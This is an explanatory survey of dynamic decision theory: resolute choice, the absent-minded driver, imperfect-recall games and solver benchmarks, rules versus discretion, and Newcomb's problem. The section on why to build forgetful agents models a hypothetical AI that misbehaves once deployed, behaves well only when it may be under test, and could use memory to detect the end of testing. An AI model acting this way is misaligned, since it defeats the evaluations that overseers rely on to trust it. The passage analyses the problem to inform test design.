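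A sophisticated agent can do this calculation too, because a good forecast of its later choices includes any willpower it has. If it knows it would wait on Friday, it won't pay for the lock. So the feasibility objection doesn't settle what an agent should do if it *can* keep a plan it no longer likes.

### Is it rational to carry the plan out?

Critics of resoluteness say that an agent should abandon a plan it would no longer choose. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends this view as part of a money-pump argument for expected utility theory.

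The urn can be used as a money pump. The agent is initially guaranteed the sure prize whichever ball it draws, and a trader plans to offer the gamble in exchange for that prize if the ball is white. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would accept. If the trader offers to stay away for a fee of 0.005, the agent pays, although it could have kept the full value of 1 by refusing every offer. This is essentially the same payment it made to McClennen's entrepreneur. McClennen takes it as a reason to be resolute, while on Gustafsson's approach it is a reason to stop weighting risk this way.

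A resolute agent is safe from any such scheme that it can foresee in full. It compares all its plans at the start, including the plan to refuse every offer. If its scoring rule always favours a plan that does better in every case, it will never choose one that is certain to leave it worse off than refusing. Foresight alone does not give this protection. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) constructs a pump that works even against agents who reason backwards from the end, if the exploiter is persistent. Rabinowicz considers resolute choice as an alternative and questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

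Gustafsson replies that resoluteness sounds plausible only until its defenders explain how it is supposed to work. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all.

| What adopting a plan is supposed to do | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| It leads the agent to act against its preferences | The preferences should already cover everything the agent cares about, so acting against them is irrational |
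| It changes the agent's preferences to fit the plan | If the agent must drop its old preferences to avoid exploitation, there was something wrong with them |
| It makes the agent unable to deviate | Planning does not remove this ability, and binding oneself, as Odysseus did, is a separate option |
| It gives the agent a second-order preference for being steadfast | If steadfastness matters to the agent, its ordinary preferences should already reflect that |
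| It makes the agent value an outcome more if it kept to the plan | Having once made a plan is not in itself a reason to care about keeping it |
| It decides the matter when the agent does not prefer to deviate | Deviating may still be perfectly rational in such a case |

The last explanation is the most modest, and it would be enough for Abraham at the foot of the mountain, who does not prefer turning back to going on. On Gustafsson's view, turning back may show that setting out was a mistake, but that does not make turning back irrational once staying at home is no longer possible.

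Machina's defenders would object most to the idea that agents should ignore what might have happened. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers to give her the treat, although without the toss she would be indifferent between the children. The fact that Benjamin could have won seems to affect what she should do now. Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness, so a treat that Abigail receives after a fair toss is a different outcome from one she receives without it. This is convincing for the mother, but it would be stranger to say that the urn agent's prize becomes a different prize because the agent could have drawn an orange ball.

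Gustafsson's argument is strongest where it is reasonable to blame the agent's preferences. Someone who thinks people should not favour today merely because it is today can say that the mistake on Friday is the present bias itself. A person without the bias would wait for the 15 and not need to be resolute. Someone who accepts expected utility can say something similar about the urn. This diagnosis does not fit the toxin puzzle, because wanting more money and less illness is reasonable. Critics of resoluteness have to say that the billionaire rewards people for being able to form an intention that would be irrational to carry out, and that a rational person may therefore miss the prize.

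### Must planning and doing agree?

The philosopher Brian Weatherson defends the Single Choice Principle, which would rule out the urn agent's change of mind. It applies to problems in which the agent has only one real choice to make. If it is rational to decide in advance to take an option at that choice, it must be rational to take it then. On this view, asking what to do if the ball is white is the same as asking what to do once you know it is white.

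The urn problem contains only one choice. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the agent chooses the sure prize if it considers the question at 8:55 and the gamble if it considers it at 9:05. Weatherson argues that the principle forces Buchak's risk function to be linear, *r*(*p*) = *p*, which turns risk-weighted utility back into expected utility. The objection is only that the agent is inconsistent. Weatherson accepts that violating the principle does not in itself lead to a sure loss, and in the urn problem nobody can exploit the agent without adding further offers.

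A resolute agent does not satisfy the principle, even though it does what it planned. Resolute theorists deny that the two questions are the same. At 8:55 the agent evaluates a whole gamble, and much of its value comes from the orange balls. At 9:05 it evaluates only the part that remains. An agent that first learned of the problem after drawing white would have no plan to keep, and could reasonably gamble. The resolute agent takes the sure prize because it has a plan, and the principle does not allow a plan to make that difference.

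Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to consistency, because they disagree about what the agent's choice has to be consistent with. Weatherson's principle is attractive when the other branches seem irrelevant to what the agent can still achieve, but harder to accept for someone who thinks the overall risk of a plan matters in its own right, since that risk includes branches the agent will never reach.

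Schwarz considers the related principle that any plan that is rational to choose should also be rational to carry out. The principle applies to agents with stable desires who make several choices and learn nothing relevant about the world in between. It doesn't cover present bias, where the agent's desires change, or the urn case, where the agent sees the ball. Schwarz describes a scenario in which some forms of causal decision theory violate the principle. Under those theories, a plan can be rational to choose but not to carry out, even without present bias or new information.

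Resolute theorists who care about a plan's overall risk must also decide how much the plan covers. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that, on common assumptions about dynamic choice, rational agents are guided by their attitudes to courses of action that extend over time. If so, risk-weighted theory and expected utility theory recommend approximately the same choices.

For example, suppose a fair coin toss wins 3 or loses 1. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², one toss is worth −1 + 0.25 × 4, or 0, so the agent has no reason to accept it. A plan to accept 100 independent tosses is worth about 89, not far below its expected value of 100, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. An agent that evaluates the tosses together will therefore accept them all, though it may turn down every one if it evaluates them separately.

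Thoma adds that a risk-weighted theorist can avoid this result by being more permissive about dynamic choice, or about where one decision problem ends and another begins. But the theorist can then no longer claim that the theory describes a steady attitude to risk, because the same person's choices could vary with how they grouped their decisions. Rachael Briggs had earlier argued that risk-weighted agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Replying to criticism from Briggs and Richard Pettigrew, Buchak maintains that such agents are rational but concedes that the theory has costs.

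### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a parallel debate about how a person's own future failings affect what they ought to do now. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard case in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has time. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write the review, even though nothing would prevent him.

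Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining so that somebody else can write it is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, which judges an act by what would happen if the person performed it. Accepting would lead to 0, so he ought to decline. Possibilists judge an act by the best available course of action that includes it. Accepting is part of the course worth 10, so he ought to accept.

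If he accepts the invitation, as the possibilist advises, the book goes without a review. Actualism avoids that result but seems too lenient. He may decline because he is lazy, while a conscientious colleague with the same invitation would have to accept and do the work. The problem is more serious when someone would follow a harmless act with a terrible one. Actualism may then permit them to do something moderately bad to prevent the terrible act, although they could do neither.

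Jackson and Pargetter agree that the best complete course is to accept and write, and that he ought to do the two together. But they deny that he therefore ought to accept. This sounds odd, since he cannot do both without accepting. They can explain it by saying that the two judgements compare different alternatives. He compares the whole course with other whole courses, but when he considers accepting alone, he has to include what he would do afterwards.

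The actualist professor reasons like a sophisticated agent, who treats a later choice as something to predict. Possibilism differs slightly from resolute choice, because it holds that the professor ought to accept even if he will not write the review, whereas a resolute professor accepts and then writes it. A naive professor would also accept, because he wrongly expects to do the work.

Douglas Portmore defends an intermediate view called securitism, on which a person's options are only the courses of action they can secure by what they intend now. If a firm intention today would lead Professor Procrastinate to write the review, he ought to accept. If he would put the work off no matter what he intended today, he ought to decline, even though he would still be able to write the review when the book arrived. Promising to pay the editor for every week of delay could change what he ought to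 do, if it would get him to start writing.

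## What if the agent cannot remember its earlier choices?

The agents who abandoned their plans in the previous examples had changed their tastes, weighed risk unusually or lacked willpower. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver whose only weakness is a bad memory but who still seems to have a reason to drop a good plan.

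The driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all this in advance.

Economists say that an agent has imperfect recall if it forgets what it knew or did earlier in the same decision problem. The driver has an extreme form, absentmindedness, because he cannot tell whether he has been in his present situation before. By backward induction, he should drive past the first exit and take the second, but he can't follow a policy that treats the two exits differently.

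If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Tossing a coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. If he drives on with probability *p* at every exit, the trip is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

John Isbell showed in 1957 that randomising can beat every fixed choice only if the agent is absentminded. When a situation can arise only once in a run, the value of a policy is a linear function of the probabilities used in that situation, so some single act does at least as well as any mixture. The driver may use the same probability twice in one trip, which produces the squared term.

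### Second thoughts at the exit

Suppose first that the driver has no way to randomise, so his best plan is to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he reasons that he was going to pass both, so this exit is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting would bring 0 at the first or 4 at the second, an average of 2, while driving on brings 1. He now prefers to exit, although he wants the same things as before and always knew that he would reach an exit. But if exiting is the right conclusion, he would have reached it at the first exit too, so he must be at the first exit now. There he should drive on, which returns him to his original plan, and the same reasoning applies again.

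With randomising, the plan is to drive on with probability 2/3. The driver then meets the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits he meets are first exits. His credence, or degree of belief, that he is at the first exit is 3/5. Suppose he now considers a new probability *p* for this exit and any later one. That is worth 4*p* − 3*p*² from the first exit and 4 − 3*p* from the second, so he expects

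3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*) = 1.6 + 1.2*p* − 1.8*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to the plan gives 1.6, so he seems to have a reason to change.

A driver who changes his mind in this way at every exit does so at the first one, and a probability of 1/3 at both exits averages only 1 point per trip. Dropping from 2/3 to 1/3 loses him a third of a point if he is at the first exit and gains him one point if he is at the second. But to get that gain, he would have to keep to 2/3 at the first exit and change his mind only at the second, which he can't arrange because he can't tell the exits apart.

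Changing the plan also changes the driver's credence that he is at the first exit, because a driver who exits more often is more likely to be there. Piccione and Rubinstein find that he would keep his plan after this kind of review only if it has him drive on with probability 4/9. That plan has an expected payoff of about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

### Choosing only the present act

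Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. On their analysis, the driver can determine only what he does at the exit where he is. He knows that he reasons in the same way at the other exit, but he can't make that choice from here. He should therefore hold his behaviour there fixed at 2/3 and compare two acts:

- Exit now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- Drive on now: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

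(The 2 is his expected payoff on reaching the second exit, where he exits a third of the time.) The two acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. With other probabilities, he would have a reason. If he planned to toss a coin at each exit, for example, driving on would be worth 2 and exiting only 4/3, so he would want to drive on more often.

He expects 8/5 at an exit but 4/3 in the bar because the first figure is an average per exit and the second is an average per trip. Three typical trips earn a total of 4, or 4/3 per trip, and reach five exits. He can expect 4/3 at each of the three first exits and 2 at each of the two second exits, which averages 8/5 per exit.

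In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) show the same effect in a passenger who has no control over the car. The car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits. The passenger's credence that it will pass both is 1/4 at the start and 1/3 at an exit. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits loses $5 on average at the start but appears to gain $3.33 on average at an exit. A passenger who buys a ticket at every exit they reach gains $5 a trip on average, because they hold two tickets whenever the car passes both exits.

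In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that the driver might control only his present act, but see no reason why he must treat a change of act as a one-off, since he will face identical circumstances at the next exit. They also insist that the paradox keeps its full force when he cannot randomise. Neither fixed policy then passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. A driver who always drives on would rather exit, and one who always exits must be at the first exit, where driving on once and then exiting would take him home.

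Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the model, arguing that a decision problem should never include two choices in the same run that the agent can't tell apart. Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who each act at most once, are equally likely to come first, and take the other's behaviour as given. The only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to drive on with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always drives on. Its average payoff is 2, which is higher than any policy can achieve in the original problem. Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anybody would think about a trip home in this way.

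The driver could also skip the comparison at the exit and carry out the plan, or work it out again from the beginning. Wei Dai recommends this in a LessWrong post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and it is how updateless choice applies here. This approach needs no credence about which exit he has reached, and it works even if he can't randomise. It doesn't explain what that credence is for, which a commenter on the post considers a drawback.

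### Matching the credence to the decision theory

The credence of 3/5 comes from counting exits, a method philosophers dispute. Their usual example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters toss a fair coin, wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, "thirders" say her credence in heads should be 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say it should be 1/2, because the coin lands heads in half of all experiments. A halfer driver who follows the plan divides the probability of each trip equally among the exits it reaches, which gives a credence of 2/3 that he is at the first exit.

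Whether the driver sticks to the plan depends on his credence about which exit he is at and on his decision theory. Under CDT, he assumes that changing his choice at this exit doesn't affect his choice at the other. Under EDT, he takes his choice as evidence that he chooses the same way at both exits, so he evaluates a new probability of exiting as if it applied to both.

| | Thirder credence | Halfer credence |
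|---|---|---|
| CDT | Keeps the plan | Prefers to drive on (5/3 against 4/3) |
| EDT | Changes *p* to about 0.53 | Keeps the plan |

A thirder who uses EDT goes wrong by counting a trip past both exits twice, although the driver receives its payoff only once, as another comment under Dai's post points out. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, therefore pair CDT with thirder credences and EDT with halfer ones. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox disappears for halfers, but the table supports this only if they also assume that the driver follows the same rule at both exits.

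A bet described by Piccione and Rubinstein shows how pairing beliefs with the wrong decision method can lose money. A fair coin decides whether a traveller passes one junction or two identical ones. At each junction, someone offers a bet that wins $1.10 if there is only one junction and loses $1 if there are two. A halfer who considers each offer separately accepts every time, winning $1.10 on half of all trips and losing $2 on the other half. A halfer who treats acceptance as a rule for every junction takes the full $2 loss into account and declines.

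### Policies that no single act improves

The tie at 8/5 is an instance of a general result. A policy's ex ante value is a polynomial in its act probabilities, because the chance of each run is the product of the probabilities along the way. Tewolde and colleagues use this to connect the value of a single act to the value of the whole policy. If the agent makes an act slightly more likely in some situation, the policy's value changes at a rate equal to

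(expected number of visits to the situation) × (expected value of doing the act there once)

If the driver drives on with probability *c* and exits with probability *e*, the trip is worth 4*ce* + *c*². The derivative of this value is 4*c* with respect to *e* and 4*e* + 2*c* with respect to *c*. Under the plan, both equal 8/3, which is the expected number of visits, 5/3, times a value of 8/5 per visit.

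A policy is a CDT equilibrium if, in every situation it reaches, the agent cannot do better by changing its act on one occasion. Tewolde and colleagues use the formula above to prove that these policies are exactly the first-order optima (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, points) of the ex ante value. At such a point, no small shift of probability from one act to another raises the value at a positive rate. An ex ante optimal policy must be a first-order optimum, since otherwise a small shift would improve it. So every ex ante optimal policy is a CDT equilibrium, provided the agent may randomise.

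The result also assumes that an agent who could mistake the second exit for the first could also mistake the first for the second. But a driver might recognise the first exit when he is there and be unsure at the second. Board drops the assumption in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and constructs a case in which the best plan fails the test.

A policy can pass the test without being the best one. Suppose an agent chooses between A and B twice, with no memory and no way to tell the first choice from the second. It earns 1 for choosing A twice, 3 for choosing B twice and 0 otherwise. "Always A" passes the test because choosing B just once would lower the payoff from 1 to 0, but "always B" earns 3.

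A much worse policy also passes. If the agent chooses B with probability *q*, its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)² + 3*q*². This is lowest at *q* = 1/4, where it equals 0.75. Yet with the other choice held fixed at that policy, A and B are both worth 0.75, so the agent has no reason to change either act.

Under EDT, this agent would reject "always A", because it would take choosing B now as evidence that it chooses B both times. This requires that the agent cannot tell the two choices apart. If it knows whether it is making the first or the second choice, and forgets only what it did before, a change in one choice is no longer evidence about the other, and EDT permits "always A" too. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the loss has no upper limit, because raising the payoff for the better pair of acts leaves the worse equilibrium in place.

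The agent in these examples considers the whole sequence of decisions and gives every payoff its full weight. It still does badly because it judges each act with the rest of its behaviour held fixed. That did no harm in the machine example, but here the better policy requires two changes at once, and neither is an improvement on its own.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Comparing whole policies avoids these traps, but it can take a lot of computation. An agent with perfect recall can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard, as Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992, so a method that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to many other problems that have none known.

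A party game shows where the difficulty comes from. A host has a long list of conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Carol comes". The host picks one at random and asks the agent, one guest at a time, whether each of the three guests it names will come. The agent doesn't know which condition the host picked and forgets each question after answering it. It wins 1 if its answers satisfy the condition. The agent must give the same answer about Ann whichever condition was picked, so a policy that doesn't randomise is a guest list. The agent can be sure of winning only if one list satisfies every condition, and deciding whether such a list exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

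Finding an approximate answer is not much easier in the worst case. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that, when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard to tell whether an agent can reach a given target or must fall short of it by a fixed margin, for any margin below 1/8.

CDT equilibria are easier to find. A computer can start with any policy and repeatedly shift probability towards the acts that raise the policy's value. This procedure, gradient descent, gets close to a first-order optimum in time that grows polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. The result depends on the starting policy. In the example with A and B, the procedure reaches "always B" if the initial probability of B is above 1/4 and "always A" if it is below.

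### A benchmark for forgetful agents

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first benchmark for such problems, with 61 instances of three types. In the simulation problems, an agent cannot tell whether it is in a test or has been deployed. In the detection problems, which resemble the game Battleships, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates. It remembers those it finds but forgets which unsuitable ones it has checked. The third type consists of randomly generated trees. The largest trees have more than 20 million nodes.

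The main comparison is between gradient descent and regret matching, which researchers had previously used mostly for two-player games such as poker. For each act in each situation, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that act would have been than the agent's current mixture. It chooses each act with probability proportional to its total, ignoring acts with negative totals. A variant, regret matching+, resets negative totals to zero after every round. Neither method has parameters to tune, unlike gradient descent, which needs a well-chosen step size.

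Tewolde and colleagues also ran AMSGrad, a gradient method that adjusts its own step sizes, and Gurobi, a commercial program that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes.

| Method | Instances on which it converged | Instances on which no other method found a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 28% | 36% |
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
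| Regret matching+ | 90% | 70% |

The test setup favoured the gradient methods, since it used the best of four step sizes for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. Regret matching+ was still clearly better than plain gradient descent. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, regret matching+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. Its advantage over AMSGrad is less clear. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad took 23 minutes to find a policy worth 15.87, while regret matching+ took over three hours to find one worth 16.36.

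Gurobi could solve only fairly small instances. Among the instances the paper describes in detail, whenever Gurobi finished, the faster methods had found a policy of the same value. The traps in the A and B example may therefore be less common in practice than the theory allows, but this evidence comes only from problems small enough to solve exactly. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both end up arbitrarily far below the best policy.

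When they ran the experiments, nobody had proved that regret matching would converge on problems like these. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for regret matching+ in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization*. With suitable starting totals, it comes within an error *ε* of a first-order optimum in a number of rounds that grows no faster than 1/*ε*⁴.

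Plain regret matching has no such guarantee. On some problems it needs exponentially many rounds, because a good act can build a large negative total early and the method does not choose that act until the total recovers. There was little sign of this in the benchmark, where the plain version found equally good policies and converged only slightly less often.

### Why build an agent that forgets?

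A designer may deliberately want a machine to forget, for example to protect privacy. Tewolde and colleagues mention a driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is to decide when to hand back control, yet it may not be allowed to keep any record of the driver. Similarly, when a medical system is looking for blood donors, people might tell it about their health only if it will delete the details of everyone it turns down.

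Testing is another reason an agent might be left without memory of its earlier choices. In 2015, it emerged that some Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests. A test of an AI agent is informative only if the agent cannot detect it, and an agent that remembered its earlier tests might work out when testing had ended.

Suppose an agent earns 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. Before deployment there is a 4/5 chance of a test and, if the agent passes, a 4/5 chance of one more. Misbehaving in a test ends the process with a payoff of 0. An agent that always misbehaves earns 2 on average and has no reason to change any single choice, because behaving well just once would bring only 1.8. The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43. The tests give even a badly motivated agent a reason to behave well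 more often than not, but only if it evaluates its policy as a whole.

An agent can also count as forgetful without losing any data. A company might run copies of one recommendation program on many phones that are out of contact for a day. Each copy lacks the data the others have collected, so together they act like a single agent with imperfect recall. If every copy showed the same content, the company would learn very little about what users like, so the program should randomise. Poker programs, by contrast, deliberately discard unimportant details of earlier play to make room for a finer model of the current position. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em did this.

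Designers often have to decide what an agent will forget before they know exactly what it will be for. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) studies the largest factor by which better information could multiply an agent's earnings under any non-negative payoffs. For example, if a used car is equally likely to be good or bad, an inspection can at most double what a buyer expects to gain. A factor close to 1 guarantees that an agent that forgets the information will lose only a small share of its earnings, whatever its goals turn out to be.

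Berker and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, computing this factor for a lost memory is harder than solving an NP-complete problem. Their analysis leaves out absentminded agents, but the driver's loss is easy to calculate from his payoffs. With a reliable memory he would always get home, and his trip would be worth 4 instead of 4/3.

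## What if the world responds to the policy and not only to the acts?

A better memory would have solved the absent-minded driver's problem, but it doesn't help an agent whose surroundings react to how it is going to choose, as the maintenance contractor did after reading the operator's instructions before the first round. Governments often face this difficulty, because people plan around what they expect a government to do.

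Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can end up with a worse result than it could have had even if it shares its citizens' aims, knows exactly what its measures will do, and takes the best available measure every time. The paper is one of two joint articles for which they received the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

Their main example is inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation turns out as people expected, and falls by one point for every point by which inflation exceeds expectations. The government's score is 7, minus the unemployment rate, minus a quarter of the square of the inflation rate. If inflation can be 0% (low) or 2% (high), the scores in this illustration are:

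| | Government chooses low | Government chooses high |
|---|---|---|
| People expect low | 2 | 3 |
| People expect high | 0 | 1 |

The government scores one point more with high inflation than with low, whatever people expect. Firms and workers understand this, so they expect high inflation when they set prices and wages. The government then does best to allow it, and scores 1. Unemployment stays at 5%, so the inflation achieves nothing. The government scores 2 if a rule that everyone believes forces it to keep inflation low. The economists Barro and Gordon explain that it can't do even better by surprising people, because once people understand its incentives, they adjust their expectations until no consistent pattern of surprises remains.

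The payoffs are the same as for the machine that wears out, with high inflation replacing hard running and people's expectations replacing the machine's condition. But expectations depend on what the government is about to do, whereas the machine's condition depended on what the operator had already done. A foresighted operator who compared only acts earned 21 over ten rounds, but a government that reasons the same way over ten years scores only 10. Everyone knows it will choose high inflation in the last year, so nothing it does in year nine can improve expectations for year ten. It therefore chooses high inflation in year nine too, and so on back to the first year.

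Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result "is not due to myopia", since the government takes the whole future into account. They locate the mistake in a two-period model. The public makes a decision *x*₁ in the first period, partly on the basis of the measure *g*₂ that it expects in the second. By the time the government chooses *g*₂, the public has already made its decision, so the government leaves out this term:

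(effect of *g*₂ on *x*₁) × (total effect of *x*₁ on social welfare)

The best plan includes it. For the machine, the first factor is zero because nothing in one round depends on what the operator will do in a later round.

The same term explains some familiar laws. If people build houses on a flood plain, the government's best response may be to build expensive dams and levees. People who foresee this will build there, although everyone would be better off if the land stayed empty and needed no dams. A law against building solves the problem. Patents solve a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everybody copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent.

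Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, identifies two features of all these cases. People's present choices depend on the measures they expect, and those choices affect others in ways they don't take into account. A binding rule is one remedy, and reputation can be another if the situation has no known end. Suppose people trust the government until it first breaks its word, and expect high inflation for ever afterwards. The calculation is then the same as for the machine that runs for ever, so the government keeps its word if its discount factor is at least one half.

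A reputation depends on what people can observe. A central bank can peg its exchange rate, which everyone sees, or control the growth of the money supply, which people may only be able to infer from inflation. If it controls the money supply, an honest bank can lose its reputation because a chance rise in inflation looks like a broken promise. Stokey builds on a model by Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe in which a bank that cannot bind itself prefers the peg, even if the peg controls inflation somewhat less precisely, while a bank that can bind itself chooses the more precise instrument. Stokey adds that rules can also restrain short-sighted governments, which is a different problem from the one Kydland and Prescott found.

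### Newcomb's problem

In *An economic Newcomb problem*, Broome (1989) calls the theory of rational expectations "a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem". Robert Nozick published the original problem in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

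| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the predictor is equally accurate whichever choice people make, taking one box pays more on average at any accuracy above 50.05%. At 75% accuracy, people who take one box receive $750,000 on average, and those who take both receive 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000, or $251,000.

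EDT compares these averages and recommends one box. CDT recommends both, because if the person thinks the opaque box is full with probability *q*, taking one box is worth *q* × $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* quotes a version that makes the causal argument clearer. On Friday, a psychologist pays $1 million into someone's bank account if he predicts that they will refuse a $1,000 bill he will offer them on Monday. Refusing the bill on Monday can't affect whether the deposit was made.

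In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and the rest gave neither answer. The problem also resembles real situations. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that employers try to predict whether their staff will be trustworthy, and that someone predicting an AI system might be able to read its source code.

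A causal agent will pay to commit itself to taking one box if it can do so early enough. In Everitt and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can sign a contract that costs $300,000 and imposes a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs if it can do so before the prediction. The penalty makes taking one box the better choice, the predictor foresees this, and the agent ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it will take one box anyway. Once the predictor has set up the boxes, a causal agent doesn't sign either.

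In this simple form of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes one box even if it only evaluates single acts. The problem therefore doesn't test whether to evaluate acts or policies, though people often treat it as if it does. Evaluating acts and evaluating policies can lead to different choices when the agent has more than one decision to make.

### Two sequential versions of EDT

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, an agent alternates between acting and observing. A hidden fact about the world may influence both its observations and its acts, so its acts are evidence about that fact. When an evidential agent forecasts its next observation, it can condition either on its next act alone or on everything its policy would have it do from now on.

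CDT has only one natural version. A causal agent supposes an act by imagining it set from outside, which reveals nothing about the hidden fact. Everitt and colleagues prove that supposing all of a policy's later acts this way does not change the forecast of the next observation.

The difference appears if the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. These are the values that each theory assigns at the start, with a 99% accurate predictor and a box that is full half the time:

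| Policy | EDT, next act | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

In the first row, the agent that conditions on its next act treats looking as unrelated to what the box contains, so it expects a full box half the time. The agent that conditions on its whole policy counts its later choice to take one box as evidence that the box is full, so it expects a full box 99% of the time.

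But neither evidential agent will carry out that policy. Once it has seen what is in the opaque box, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes brings another $1,000. Everitt and colleagues let an agent adopt only a policy it will still prefer at each later step, so both evidential agents refuse to look. The agent that conditions on its next act would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking.

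In a second example, the two versions give different advice. Half of all agents carry a parasite that will make them ill, at a cost of 10, unless they pay a doctor 4 to remove it. The parasite also attracts its hosts to cats. An infected agent strokes a kitten 80% of the time and a healthy one 20% of the time, and stroking is worth 1. Among agents who skip the doctor, all the healthy ones meet a kitten, but only a fifth of the infected ones do, and the rest of the infected fall ill at once. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, because stroking it would be evidence that they are infected.

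If the agent conditions only on its next act, skipping the doctor gives it a 40% chance of falling ill at once, and the policy of skipping is worth about −4.3. Seeing the doctor loses only 4, so the agent goes. If it conditions on its whole policy, it also counts its later refusal to stroke the kitten as evidence that it is healthy. Its chance of falling ill at once drops to 10/31 and the policy is worth about −3.5, so it skips the doctor.

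Those numbers, however, depend on a technicality: the model gives agents who have already fallen ill a meaningless second act, which matches the policy only half the time. This halves the weight of the cases in which the agent falls ill at once. Without the meaningless act, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1 to the agent that conditions on its whole policy, and both versions would recommend going. The example does show that the two versions can disagree, but the disagreement depends on the meaningless act and is not really due to the kitten.

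Everitt and colleagues think a decision theory should be judged by how much utility it obtains. By that standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem, and EDT fails in the parasite problem because it recommends leaving the kitten alone, which gives up a pleasure without making anyone healthier.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

An updateless agent in Newcomb's problem would take only the opaque box even after looking inside it, because that was the best policy before it looked. It would leave the $1,000 behind even if it saw that the box was empty, as it would be about 1% of the time. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid looking and doesn't need a contract to commit itself to taking one box.

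Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on LessWrong in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), which focuses on what to suppose when evaluating a choice. FDT treats a decision as the output of a procedure. If the predictor worked out what that procedure would do, the prediction and the choice must vary together, just as two calculators of the same make must give the same answer to the same sum. FDT therefore recommends taking one box. It also recommends stroking the kitten, because what the procedure recommends has no effect on whether the parasite was there.

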